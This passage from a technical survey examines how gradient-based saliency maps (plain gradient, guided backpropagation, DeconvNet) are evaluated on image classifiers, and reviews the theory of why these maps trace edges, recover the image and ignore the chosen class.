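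After GrabCut, a map that marks only an object's edges can score as well as one that marks the whole object. For example, a map might mark only a two-pixel-wide band just inside the border of a square object of 100 by 100 pixels. The band has 784 pixels, so its IoU with the object is about 8%, even though it is in exactly the right place. If the object and background are each a single, different colour, GrabCut will fill the square and raise the IoU to nearly 100%, the same score that a map filling the square evenly would get.

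DeSaliNet's sharper maps scored slightly below the plain gradient on AlexNet and level with it on VGG-16. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspected that GrabCut works better with a diffuse map, because one that concentrates on the object's boundaries may leave "holes" in the segmentation. That seems plausible, since the strongest pixels of an outline are a poor sample of the colours inside it, for example when a dark animal has a light patch on its flank. Either way, the IoU scores measure where the maps are strong, but not whether they mark edges or interiors.

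### Categories that the networks had not been trained on

Only 215 of the 445 categories were among the 1,000 classes the networks had trained on. For the other 230, the backward pass had no correct class to start from. It started from the highest-scoring class, which might be a close relative of the animal in the picture or something unrelated, but the maps still did well on average.

Mahendran and Vedaldi take this as a sign that the networks learn what objects in general look like. It fits their view that the ReLU masks, not the chosen class, determine where the map is strong. But they give no separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar categories, so readers can't check whether performance drops on the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar categories also come from the same two branches of ImageNet as the familiar ones, and a network trained on many kinds of animal will have filters that respond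 to fur, eyes and legs. Photographs of chemical plants or cell cultures would be a much harder test of "objects in general".

### Boxes around objects

Simonyan and colleagues had used the plain gradient in a similar way in 2013, in a public competition to locate objects in ImageNet photographs. Entrants could name five classes for each image and had to draw a box for each class. An answer counted as correct if one of the five had the right class and a sufficiently accurate box. To draw a box, Simonyan and colleagues took the object's colours from the 5% of pixels with the highest values in the map and the background's colours from the lowest 30%. They then segmented the image by colour and drew the box around the largest connected region.

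This gave an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from boxes. The team's entry from the previous year, an older type of system that also learned from boxes, had an error of 50.0% on the same data. Part of the 46.4% is unrelated to the map, because the network's five guesses missed the right class for 17.7% of the validation images, and no box could have corrected that. The rules also don't penalise a map for ignoring the class. If an image has one main object, using the same box for all five guesses can still pair the right class with the right box.

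In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) supplied the correct label so that classification mistakes would not affect the results. They thresholded each map from GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, and drew the tightest box around what remained. The error was 41.6% both for the plain gradient and for what they call an improved version of DeconvNet, most likely guided backpropagation. Neither the competition nor this experiment included a score for a fixed box in the middle of the image.

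### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues also devised a test called the pointing game. They compute the map for a category present in the photograph and look only at the map's highest point, which counts as a hit if it lies on an object of that category or within 15 pixels of one. Accuracy is the share of hits, averaged over categories. The test doesn't depend on segmentation or on how much of the object a map covers.

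Many photographs in the two datasets, PASCAL VOC and COCO, contain several kinds of object. Results are reported separately for a difficult subset, in which the named category fills less than a quarter of the photograph and at least one other category is present. The baseline always points at the centre.

| Accuracy in % | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
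| Centre of the picture | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Plain gradient, VGG-16 | 76.0 | 56.8 | 37.1 | 30.7 |
| Improved DeconvNet, VGG-16 | 75.5 | 52.8 | 38.6 | 30.8 |
| Plain gradient, GoogLeNet | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Improved DeconvNet, GoogLeNet | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |

On the full VOC set, always choosing the image centre scores 69.5%, which makes it hard for other methods to stand out. The difficult subset is more informative. On that subset, the plain gradient beats the centre by 14 to 19 points, and the improved DeconvNet beats it by 7 to 10.

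The accuracy figures are at best suggestive evidence that the maps respond to the named class. A map without any class sensitivity should struggle on the difficult subset. Suppose a photograph contains a large dog and a small ball, and the map peaks on the dog whichever category is named. Only the "ball" query belongs to the difficult subset, and the map gets it wrong. But such a map wouldn't always fail, because a photograph with two small objects also qualifies, and there it would be right for one of the two. To test for class sensitivity, one would have to count how often the map for "ball" peaks on the dog and the map for "dog" peaks on the ball. The accuracy figures don't include these counts.

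In another experiment, they constructed an opposite for each class, such as "non-elephant", by reversing the sign of the weights that lead into the class score. They scaled the maps for the class and its opposite to the same total and subtracted one from the other. This doesn't work for the plain gradient, because the two maps differ only in sign and their absolute values cancel completely. For the improved DeconvNet with GoogLeNet, the subtraction raised accuracy on the difficult VOC images from 49.4% to 67.7%, above the plain gradient's 61.4%. So if the improved DeconvNet is guided backpropagation, a guided map contains information about the class, but a larger component shared by "elephant" and "non-elephant" obscures it.

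Whether the same subtraction helps depends on the test. Applied to Zhang and colleagues' own method, it gave the best accuracy in every column of the pointing game results, but it raised the error for boxes on ImageNet from 38.7% to 57.0%. The subtracted map tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for a hit in the pointing game, but a box has to fit the whole object.

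### Several photographs in a grid

A way to remove both the advantage of the middle and the advantage of a conspicuous foreground is to put several photographs side by side. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, joined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid. They used only photographs that the network on its own classified with at least 99% confidence. The score for a class is the share of the map's positive values that fall into the right quarter:

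$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the quarter containing the photograph of that class, and $A^+(p)$ is the map's value at pixel $p$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A perfect map scores 1, and an evenly spread map scores 0.25. A map that has high values on the foreground objects in all four photographs, regardless of class, would also score about 0.25.

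With VGG11 and ResNet18, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation were both poor when computed down to the pixels. Rao and colleagues write that positive values were nearly as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. This agrees with the finding that the choice of class hardly affects where the maps are strong. (The 0.63 that Satkiewicz and colleagues measured for the plain gradient on their mosaics isn't directly comparable, as it covers every photograph of the target class in the mosaic.)

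The plain gradient may be correct despite its low score on this test. The network computes a score for "dog" at every position of the grid and averages them. The score at a position over the photograph of a car may be very low, but it still changes a little when the car's pixels change, and every position counts equally in the average. The derivative is therefore correctly nonzero over the car. It will still mislead someone looking for the evidence for "dog", because it measures how sensitive the average is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributes to it.

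Blurring a gradient map can reveal information about the class that pixel-level noise hides. Rao and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the pixel values and blurred the result heavily. On VGG11, the positive values then gathered in the photograph of the target class and the negative ones outside it. In one picture of a dog and a wolf, the unblurred map was strong around both animals, but the blurred map was positive only on the dog. The method didn't work on ResNet18, or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, a step that recentres the signals between layers. The result on plain VGG11 still suggests that any test that ignores the signs of the values loses some information about the class.

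A stricter version of the grid removes the connections between the photographs, so that each class score can depend on only one quarter. It also places the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything that resembles the class. Both backpropagation methods were near perfect on this test, but an untrained network would have done as well, because a backward signal can't travel along a connection that doesn't exist.

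*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) repeated the grid tests using grids of nine small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and found generally lower scores for all methods. Some of the drop comes from the larger number of images, because an evenly spread map scores 0.25 on a grid of four but 0.11 on a grid of nine.

### Newer networks and tighter masks

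Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They included the plain gradient but not guided backpropagation, so this section relies on the older figures for guided backpropagation.

On ResNet-50, the highest point of the plain gradient map fell inside the box around the object in 82% of the photographs, compared with 61% for a random point. The boxes covered 59% of the picture on average, while the objects themselves covered only 18%, so more than two thirds of a typical box was background. Measured against the exact outline of the object, 44% of the map's total strength was on the object and more than half was on the background. A pixel on the object was about three and a half times as strong, on average, as one off it. An evenly spread map would put 18% of its strength on the object,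 but this is a lenient standard, because a central blob would probably beat it easily.

With the plain gradient, the share on the object varies a great deal between networks. It was 30% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, 29% on Swin-B, another transformer, and 46% on MobileViT, which mixes convolutions with attention. Nishankar and colleagues point out that their networks also differ in size, so one can't attribute the differences to architecture alone.

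*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) also tested the plain gradient on ViT-B/16, using 565 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. The object's outline contained 41% of the map, but the map's highest point fell inside the outline in only 36% of the photographs. The peak of such a map is evidently no more reliable than the rest of it. The two studies used different photographs and scoring methods, which may explain the gap between 30% and 41%.

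### When a good map should miss the object

All these tests treat the annotated object as the right answer, which is reasonable for judging location. A map that scores higher than the central blob and the random point is stronger on objects than elsewhere, and there is good evidence that this is true of the plain gradient on convolutional networks.

Overlap with annotated objects is not a reasonable way to judge whether a map shows what the network used. For the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, a faithful map would highlight the snow and so overlap with the animal less than a random map would. Rao and colleagues object to bounding boxes for this reason, since networks are known to rely on context.

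Real cases are usually less clear-cut. When Zhang and colleagues used their own method to locate a sink, it highlighted the tap. They list this as a failure and attribute it to taps and sinks usually appearing together. But if the network did learn to recognise sinks by their taps, the map correctly showed what the network relied on, even though it missed the sink. A grid with two breeds of dog raised a similar problem. Covering the second dog changed the score for the first dog's breed, so a map that marked both dogs lost points for including a region that did affect the score.

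*Playing the Network Backward* found that the methods whose maps best overlapped the objects were not the best at identifying the pixels the network needed. It tested how well a map identified those pixels by altering pixels in order of their strength in the map and measuring how quickly the class score fell, with lower numbers for a faster fall. On ViT-B/16, a method tuned for overlap put 71% of its map on the object and scored 7.48 over the first fifth of the pixels. AttnLRP, which distributes the class score backward through the transformer, put 64% on the object but scored 6.43. The paper attributes this difference to the fact that concentrating a map on the object can remove evidence outside it that the network uses. The plain gradient did worse than both methods on both measures, with 41% on the object and a score of 8.08.

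## Theory: why the maps trace edges and resemble the photograph

Two mathematical arguments from 2018 explain why a map looks like a drawing of the photograph, and both apply even to untrained networks. Overlap scores don't explain this resemblance, since they only measure where a map is strong.

### A network with one filter

Adebayo and colleagues analysed about the smallest network that has both a convolution and a ReLU. It slides a single 3 by 3 filter over a greyscale image, passes each output through a ReLU and adds up the results. The sum is the score. For a single row of pixels $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and a filter with three weights, this becomes

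$$S = \sum_i \max(0, z_i), \qquad z_i = w_{-1}x_{i-1} + w_0 x_i + w_1 x_{i+1}$$

Each pixel affects three of the outputs $z$, so its derivative has three terms. If $a_i$ is 1 when unit $i$ is active and 0 otherwise,

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j} = w_1\, a_{j-1} + w_0\, a_j + w_{-1}\, a_{j+1}$$

As in the three-pixel network earlier, brightness affects a pixel's gradient only by determining which units are active, and here only the three units near the pixel matter. In a uniform area, either all three are active or none are, so every pixel there has the same gradient. The map can change only where the pattern of active units changes, which usually happens at an edge.

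The filter (−1, 0, 1) subtracts the pixel on the left from the pixel on the right. Applied to the row (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), it gives the outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0 at its four positions. If the derivative of the ReLU at zero is taken as 0, only the two middle units pass a signal back. One sends −1 to the second pixel and 1 to the fourth, and the other sends −1 to the third and 1 to the fifth. The resulting map, (0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0), is nonzero only around the step.

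This map is correct because the network's score of 2 comes entirely from the edge. Raising the fifth pixel to 1.1 raises the score to 2.1, and raising the second pixel to 0.1 lowers it to 1.9. The map shows only edges that the filter responds to. Reversing the row to (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) leaves no positive output, so the map is blank, although an edge detector that marks every sharp change would mark this edge too.

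The map also does not depend on contrast. The row (0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) gives exactly the same map, because the same units are active. In a photograph of a clear sky, slight noise can switch the units of such a filter on and off, and the resulting speckle can be as strong as the outline of a building. A detector that subtracts neighbouring pixels would produce an output a hundred times smaller for the faint step than for the full one.

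Adebayo and colleagues show that the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and two other methods all produce edges for this kind of network. They attribute this to the convolution, since the gradient of a linear classifier with random weights is white noise. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation maps are identical for this network. Every ReLU receives a backward signal of 1 from the sum, so the backward ReLU has no negative values to remove. Edges can therefore appear without the backward ReLU.

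Even for one filter, the argument applies only to edges that switch some unit on or off. With the filter (−1, 0, 2), a step from 1 to 2 leaves every unit active, so the map is 1 everywhere except near the ends of the row and doesn't show the step. The map can also depend on the derivative chosen at zero. Adebayo and colleagues set it to 1, which would change the map in the earlier example to (−1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1), with zeros at the step itself. Outputs of exactly zero are rare outside hand-made examples, however. About deeper networks, they say only that "perhaps a similar principle applies".

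### Many random filters

Nie and colleagues studied a network with many filters and random weights. It has a convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores, which they count as three layers. Let $y_j$ be the image patch at position $j$, written as a list of $p$ numbers, $w_i$ the $i$-th of $N$ filters, and $V_{ij}$ the weight with which that filter's response at that position enters the score of the chosen class:

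$$S = \sum_{i,j} V_{ij}\, \max(0,\, w_i^T y_j)$$

All the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. For each patch, the backward pass computes

$$g_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} h(V_{ij})\; \mathbb{1}[w_i^T y_j > 0]\; w_i$$

For the plain gradient, $h$ leaves $V_{ij}$ unchanged. For guided backpropagation, $h$ sets negative values to zero. The map is the sum of all the $g_j$, each placed at its patch's original position.

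Guided backpropagation thus takes the filters that fired on a patch and averages them with positive weights. To see what this average looks like, one can split each filter into a part that points along the patch and a part at right angles to it. At right angles, positive and negative values are equally likely among the filters that fired, so they cancel on average. Along the patch only positive values are left, because a filter with a negative value there didn't fire. The average of what remains is the mean of a Gaussian number $u$ whose negative half has been replaced by zeros:

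$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,u)] = \int_0^\infty \frac{u}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,c}\; e^{-u^2/2c^2}\, du = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40\,c$$

The average filter that gets through the ReLU mask is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[w^T y > 0]\; w\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\; \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

which is a scaled copy of the patch. The weights $V_{ij}$ are independent of the filters, so one can average the two separately and multiply the results:

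| | Average weight | Average filter let through | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0.40c, along the patch | 0 |
| DeconvNet, no pooling | 0.40c | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.40c | 0.40c, along the patch | 0.16c², along the patch |

Only guided backpropagation returns the image, which Nie and colleagues call image recovery. The image is the same for all classes because the class affects it only through the weights $V_{ij}$, which have the same average for every class.

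In the plain gradient, positive and negative weights cancel on average, leaving random scatter that becomes visible noise when the map is rescaled for display. The noise is accurate for this network, because the score depends haphazardly on the pixels.

The guided map is also a correct gradient, but of a different network. With only one ReLU layer, setting the negative signals to zero is equivalent to deleting every hidden unit that lowers the class score. With many random filters, the remaining network's score is roughly proportional to the sum of the patch lengths $\lVert y_j \rVert$. The score therefore measures the overall strength of the pixel values, in nearly the same way for every class.

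### What happens to brightness

Each patch appears in the map with its length divided out, so patches with the values (3, 4) and (30, 40) both appear as a multiple of (0.6, 0.8). Nie and colleagues conclude that the map is approximately the image itself by assuming that all patches have the same length, which isn't true of photographs.

Without that assumption, their formula gives something closer to a drawing. Each pixel returns multiplied by the sum of $1/\lVert y_j \rVert$ over all the patches that contain it. For the row (1, 1, 1, 1, 10, 10, 10, 10) and patches of two pixels, the six pixels in the middle come back, up to a common factor, as

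$$1.41,\quad 1.41,\quad 0.81,\quad 1.70,\quad 1.41,\quad 1.41$$

The dark and bright areas are now equally bright, and the step remains only as a dip on one side and a peak on the other. If the pixel values are first centred on zero, as is common, areas lighter and darker than average keep opposite signs, but their distance from the average is still lost. Even random filters, which aren't tuned to edges, therefore exaggerate edges relative to flat areas.

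The proof has been repaired, and Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt for pointing out an error in it, but they don't say what the error was. Their main text gives the average filter as $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,c$, or about 0.80c, which is correct only if one leaves out the filters that didn't fire. The proof in the appendix includes them and gets 0.40c. It still treats the filters that didn't fire as if their components perpendicular to the patch got through, when nothing does. Those components cancel on average, so the mean is correct, but they double the variance perpendicular to the patch. These errors don't change the direction of the average, and rescaling the map removes the constant.

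Sixt later studied a wider range of methods with Granz and Landgraf. Their paper, *When Explanations Lie* (2019), reports that its results agree with this analysis of guided backpropagation. It proves a different theorem for methods that pass back only positive contributions. That theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, because the backward ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear.

### Why small filters help

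With a finite number of filters, the parts at right angles don't cancel completely. Nie and colleagues estimate how many filters are enough to bring the error of the average below $\epsilon$:

$$N \approx \frac{p}{\epsilon^2}$$

up to factors that they leave out. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 takes about 2,700 filters, or on the order of a thousand, as they put it. Halving the error takes four times as many. A unit in a fully connected layer sees all of the photograph's 150,000 or so numbers, and it would take millions of units to reach the same error. This is why they name the local connections of convolutional networks, along with the backward ReLU, as a main cause of the clear pictures.

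The estimate is an upper bound, and a recognisable picture needs far fewer filters. For 256 filters with 147 weights each, the formula only guarantees an error of at most about 0.76. Yet when Nie and colleagues built such a network with random weights and 7-by-7-pixel filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture of a tabby cat. The plain gradient and DeconvNet gave noise, as the theory predicts. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods gave noise.

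They then varied the size of both networks. More filters or hidden units made the guided backpropagation map clearer, but even a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units produced a less clear map than a convolutional network with 64 filters. They had to shrink the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels for the fully connected network to keep the computation manageable.

The formula alone doesn't predict this result. The shrunken photograph has 12,288 numbers, so 70,000 units amount to nearly six per number, while 64 filters are less than half a filter for each of their 147 weights. The convolutional network still did better, probably because its patches overlap. Its filters move two pixels at a time, so each pixel lies in about 12 patches, and each patch has its own set of weights $V_{ij}$. Averaging over 12 patches reduces the noise about as much as having 12 times as many filters, which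 brings the two networks roughly level. The convolutional network's picture was also larger, and a large picture is easier to recognise through noise. The experiment supports the claim about local connections, but photographs of equal size would have made the comparison cleaner, and Nie and colleagues judged the pictures by eye.

### Max pooling and DeconvNet

DeconvNet ignores the ReLU masks, so in the three-layer network it averages over all filters, including those that point away from the patch, and their contributions cancel. Adding max pooling after the ReLU changes this. Suppose a filter's four outputs in a pooling window, after the ReLU, are 0, 0.3, 1.2 and 0. The switch sends the backward signal to the third position, which has the largest output. Whenever at least one output in a window is positive, the largest is positive too, so the switches block much of the signal that the missing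 masks would have blocked. The filters that DeconvNet lets through then tend to point towards their patches, and the backward ReLU keeps their weights positive, so the map resembles the image.

The substitute is imperfect. If a filter fires nowhere in the window, all four outputs are zero, but the switch still records one position as the winner. DeconvNet then passes back a filter that points away from the patch, while guided backpropagation would block it. If the four outputs were independent and random, this would happen one time in 16, but it probably happens more often because the patches in a window overlap and tend to resemble one another. Pooling also discards positive outputs that lose to a larger neighbour. Nie and colleagues suspect that these two exceptions cause the odd texture in DeconvNet pictures.

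The derivation assumes that a unit is active exactly when it has the largest value in its max-pooling window. This is a crude approximation, because several units in a window can be active but only one can be the maximum. The argument still holds as long as most of the maximum units are active.

When Nie and colleagues added max pooling to the random three-layer network, the DeconvNet picture changed from noise into a recognisable cat, while the saliency and guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. This fits the earlier result that DeconvNet failed in a network Springenberg and colleagues had built without pooling.

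### More layers

In a deeper network, the signals that reach the first layer's ReLUs from all the layers above take the place of the weights $V_{ij}$. Nie and colleagues argue that in a wide network with random weights, these signals are approximately independent and Gaussian with mean zero, like the $V_{ij}$. If so, the earlier analysis applies unchanged.

The proof of this step has a gap. It gets a mean of zero by treating each of a unit's weights as independent of whether the unit is active, on the grounds that a single weight among thousands hardly affects the outcome. But the three-layer network's ability to recover the image depends on this small relation between a filter's weights and whether it fired, added up over many filters. The same calculation one layer higher shows that guided signals tend to align with the activations of the layer below, so the signals aren't independent of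 those activations and the signals' mean isn't zero.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, also point out that the independence assumption fails in deeper networks. They argue that this helps the recovery. Their measure of likeness between a map $R$ and the input $x$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

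$$\alpha(R, x) = \frac{\langle R, x \rangle}{\lVert R \rVert\, \lVert x \rVert}$$

Zheng and colleagues prove that if a layer's filters all have the same length and are at right angles to one another, a signal proportional to the layer's activations gives a map at least as close to the input as a random signal does. For example, the patch (1, 7) and the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) give activations of 1 and 7. Weighting the filters by their activations returns (1, 7), which has a cosine similarity of 1 with the patch, while weighting them equally returns (1, 1), which has a similarity of 0.80. A signal partly aligned with the activations in one layer should therefore improve the recovery in the next layer down. They call this cascade alignment.

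The theorem covers only a perfectly aligned signal and a random one, so the evidence for the claim about partly aligned signals comes from an experiment. Zheng and colleagues started with the plain gradient in VGG-16 and switched to guided backpropagation one layer at a time, from the top down. The map's similarity to the photograph rose with the number of layers switched, with both random and trained weights. It was much higher with random weights, which come closer to the theorem's conditions because trained filters resemble one another more and vary more in length.

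Nie and colleagues found the same contrast between random and trained weights in their pictures. With random weights in VGG-16, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, while the plain gradient still gave noise. A random ResNet-50 gave similar results, apart from a faint grid. Nie and colleagues suspect the grid comes from the skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output.

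### How much depends on the Gaussian weights

The cancellation at right angles needs only symmetry, so the weights don't have to be Gaussian. Zheng and colleagues prove a version for any distribution in which a filter is equally likely to point in every direction. They compared three kinds of random weights in VGG-16: Gaussian weights, filters drawn evenly from a ring, and separate weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1. The ring filters, which are also equally likely to point in every direction, gave about the same similarity as the Gaussian ones. Filters made of separately drawn weights are more likely to point along the diagonals, and they did significantly worse and distorted the colours.

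That last gap is surprisingly large, because a filter's response to a patch is a sum of many terms (at least 27 in VGG-16), and such a sum is close to Gaussian for most patches even if the weights are not. Something else in the set-up may have contributed to the gap.

The theory also predicts that replacing the weights of the upper layers with new random ones would leave the guided backpropagation map largely intact, because the new weights meet the theory's assumptions as well as the old ones did. Removing most of the connections should degrade the map substantially. Zheng and colleagues kept only 0.25% of the inputs to fully connected layers and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. As predicted, the map degraded much more than when they only randomised the weights.

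### Trained filters and edges

No theorem covers trained networks. The proofs require the filters to be independent of one another and of the weights above them, and training breaks that independence. Nie and colleagues instead offer an approximation in which trained filters no longer point in all directions. This leaves "dead zones", kinds of patches on which no filter fires. These patches vanish from the map, so the image is only partly recovered.

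Many filters in the first layer of a trained network are small striped patterns that respond to edges. Suppose a network has only two filters, (−1, 1) and (1, −1). A flat patch (5, 5) gives 0 for both, so the network returns nothing for it, whereas random filters would return a multiple of (0.71, 0.71). The patch (2, 5) gives 3 for the first filter and −3 for the second, so only the first fires and the network returns a multiple of (−1, 1). This preserves the step from dark to bright but loses the patch's average brightness, which is why trained filters produce a line drawing when the same process with random filters produces the photograph.

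Zheng and colleagues examined where VGG-16 loses image information by starting the backward pass at intermediate layers, using those layers' activations as the signal. The resulting maps still lacked colour and showed mostly edges and textures, so they conclude that the network loses colour in its lower layers. The branches behind a bird were still visible, which suggests that the background disappears in higher layers.

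Nie and colleagues compared guided backpropagation maps of three photographs with the output of a simple edge detector, which subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it. The two looked much alike at first glance, but the detector drew every edge in the background, while the guided maps left some out.

All of these derivations ignore biases, the constants that a trained network adds to each filter's output before the ReLU. A bias of −0.5 turns an output of 0.3 into −0.2, which the ReLU sets to zero, so patches with faint contrast can drop out of the map. This would make a trained network's map depend more on contrast than the one-filter example suggests, and might remove some of the noise from a clear sky.

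### Recovery and decisions

Nie and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. For random networks, this follows mathematically. The guided map resembles the photograph whichever class it is computed for, even though the classes depend on the pixels in quite different ways.

Zheng and colleagues interpret much the same mathematics more favourably. They argue that the map shows which information from the photograph the network uses, even though its values aren't scores of importance. This is partly right for trained networks, because the map depends on which learned filters fired. But the mathematics supports only the claim that the information reached the upper layers. Showing that the decision depended on it requires further evidence.

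The form of the map can also mislead. Sixt and colleagues cite a finding by Geirhos and colleagues that convolutional networks often rely more on texture than on shape. The networks labelled a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin as an elephant. Guided backpropagation and related methods tend to emphasise contours. A clear outline of a cat in such a map is therefore weak evidence that the network recognised the cat by its shape, because the filters and the backward ReLU could produce that outline even if the decision depended on the fur.

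## Theory: why the maps settle on the foreground whatever class is asked about

In a network with random weights, guided backpropagation reproduces the grass behind a dog as clearly as the dog. The image-recovery theorems therefore explain why the guided map hardly depends on the class, but not why the background disappears from it after training. The plain gradient needs a separate explanation, because its map can highlight much the same region for every class even when the derivatives within that region differ. No single theorem covers all of these effects, and the explanations range from one-line proofs to comparisons of images by eye.

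### Which layers remove the background

Nie and colleagues tested which layers of a VGG-16 remove the background from the guided backpropagation map. They loaded the trained weights up to a chosen layer, left every layer above it random, and computed the map. As they moved the chosen layer from the first convolutional block to the fifth and last, more and more of the background disappeared. Loading the trained weights of the remaining layers (two convolutional and three fully connected) changed almost nothing.

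If the top layers are random, the score for "tabby" has nothing to do with cats, but the map still looks almost the same as in the fully trained network. This is good evidence that foreground selectivity doesn't require the network to have learned the classes.

Nie and colleagues also did the reverse and randomised a single layer of a trained network. The map was blurry when the first layer was random. It was clean but showed much of the background when the random layer was at the start of the third block, and the background disappeared when it was at the start of the fifth. They conclude that earlier convolutional layers matter more to the map.

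That conclusion is less certain, because a random layer also disables the trained layers above it, which receive patterns they never learned to respond to. A random layer at the start of the third block leaves only four working convolutional layers, while one at the start of the fifth leaves ten. On this reading, the background disappears between the fourth and tenth layers, which also fits the other experiment.

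Zheng and colleagues also place the loss in the higher layers, based on maps they computed starting from the activations of intermediate layers. In the maps for one photograph of a loupe, which VGG-16 mistook for a tub, colour and background faded as they moved the starting layer higher, but a drain and a human figure remained.

The likely mechanism is the ReLU masks, which block the signal wherever the upper filters don't fire. But nobody has proved this for trained networks, and Nie and colleagues leave a layer-by-layer account to future work. They tested only guided backpropagation, on a handful of photographs, and did not score the results. The plain gradient passes through the same masks, so they should confine it to the foreground too.

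### A backward path that all classes share

Why do the top layers matter so little? Every class score in VGG-16 sends its signal down through the lowest fully connected layer, fc1, which has 4,096 units. Nie and colleagues argue that all these units send back nearly the same picture, $F(x)$. If $a_{m,k} \geq 0$ is the signal that unit $m$ receives when the backward pass starts from class $k$, the rescaled map is

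$$s_k(x) \approx \frac{\sum_m a_{m,k}\, F(x)}{\sum_m a_{m,k}} = F(x)$$

and the class has dropped out.

As evidence that the pictures are the same, they show histograms of the weights of two randomly chosen fc1 units, which follow nearly the same narrow bell curve. This isn't enough, because a histogram shows which values occur but not where. Units with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have identical histograms, but their plain gradients are opposites, and after a backward ReLU their signals are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

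The backward ReLU gives a better reason to expect similar pictures. Two units with unrelated Gaussian weights send down signals with a cosine similarity of about 0. Once the backward ReLU has set the negative values to zero, both signals contain only positive numbers and zeros, and their similarity rises to

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(0,u)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\max(0,u)^2]} = \frac{1/2\pi}{1/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32$$

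where $u$ is a standard Gaussian number. If the layers below also have random weights, each further backward ReLU brings the two signals closer, to 0.49, then 0.60, and about 0.87 after ten layers. Without the backward ReLU, the similarity would stay near 0. The calculation assumes wide layers and treats the masks as independent of the weights, and trained weights aren't random, so these numbers are only a guide. They do show that units with quite different weights can produce similar guided maps.

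The formula for $s_k$ is also only approximate for guided backpropagation, because the backward ReLU is nonlinear and the full map isn't simply the sum of the maps of separate units.

Zheng and colleagues tested the idea of a shared path more directly, on a trained VGG-16. They ran the backward pass once from the strongest tenth of a layer's active units and once from the weakest tenth. When they started from a low layer, one guided map resembled the photograph noticeably more than the other. When they started from a high layer, this difference vanished and both maps approached the ordinary guided map, although the two groups shared no units. The experiment targeted a rival explanation from Binder and colleagues, that maps survive randomised weights because a few very large activations dominate them.

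### Products of non-negative matrices

For some related methods, the loss of class information is a theorem. These methods pass back only positive contributions, and one of them is the method that Zhang and colleagues entered in their own pointing game. At each layer, such a method multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries, so the whole backward pass is a long product of such matrices. With two classes and the same small matrix at every layer, the product develops like this:

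$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 13 \\ 13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left column is the map for "dog", which starts from the signal (1, 0), and the right column is the map for "cat", which starts from (0, 1). The cosine similarity between the columns is 0.80 after one layer and 0.997 after three. By then the columns are (14, 13) and (13, 14), which look the same once rescaled for display.

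A matrix whose columns all point in one direction has rank one. One can write it as $C = c\,\gamma^T$, so any starting signal $v$ gives

$$C v = (\gamma^T v)\, c$$

which is always the same picture $c$. The starting signal affects only its overall strength and sign.

Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Hajnal and Friedland had proved similar results for square matrices. The product approaches rank one because each new column is a sum of the old columns with non-negative weights, so it lies between them, and the range of their directions narrows with every layer. The conditions exclude cases such as the identity matrix, which would keep "dog" and "cat" separate through any number of layers.

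Real networks have a finite number of layers, so it matters how quickly the columns converge. In a simulation with layer sizes modelled on VGG-16, they agreed to within the computer's rounding error after seven matrices. Convolutions slow the convergence. A filter that covers a single position never mixes positions, so the signals converge separately at each one. Larger filters overlap and mix positions, but more slowly than a fully connected layer does. Until the mixing is complete, the starting class can still change the map's relative strength at different positions.

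Guided backpropagation falls outside the theorem, because its weights keep both signs and the backward ReLU makes the pass nonlinear. Two small matrices show that either outcome is possible:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

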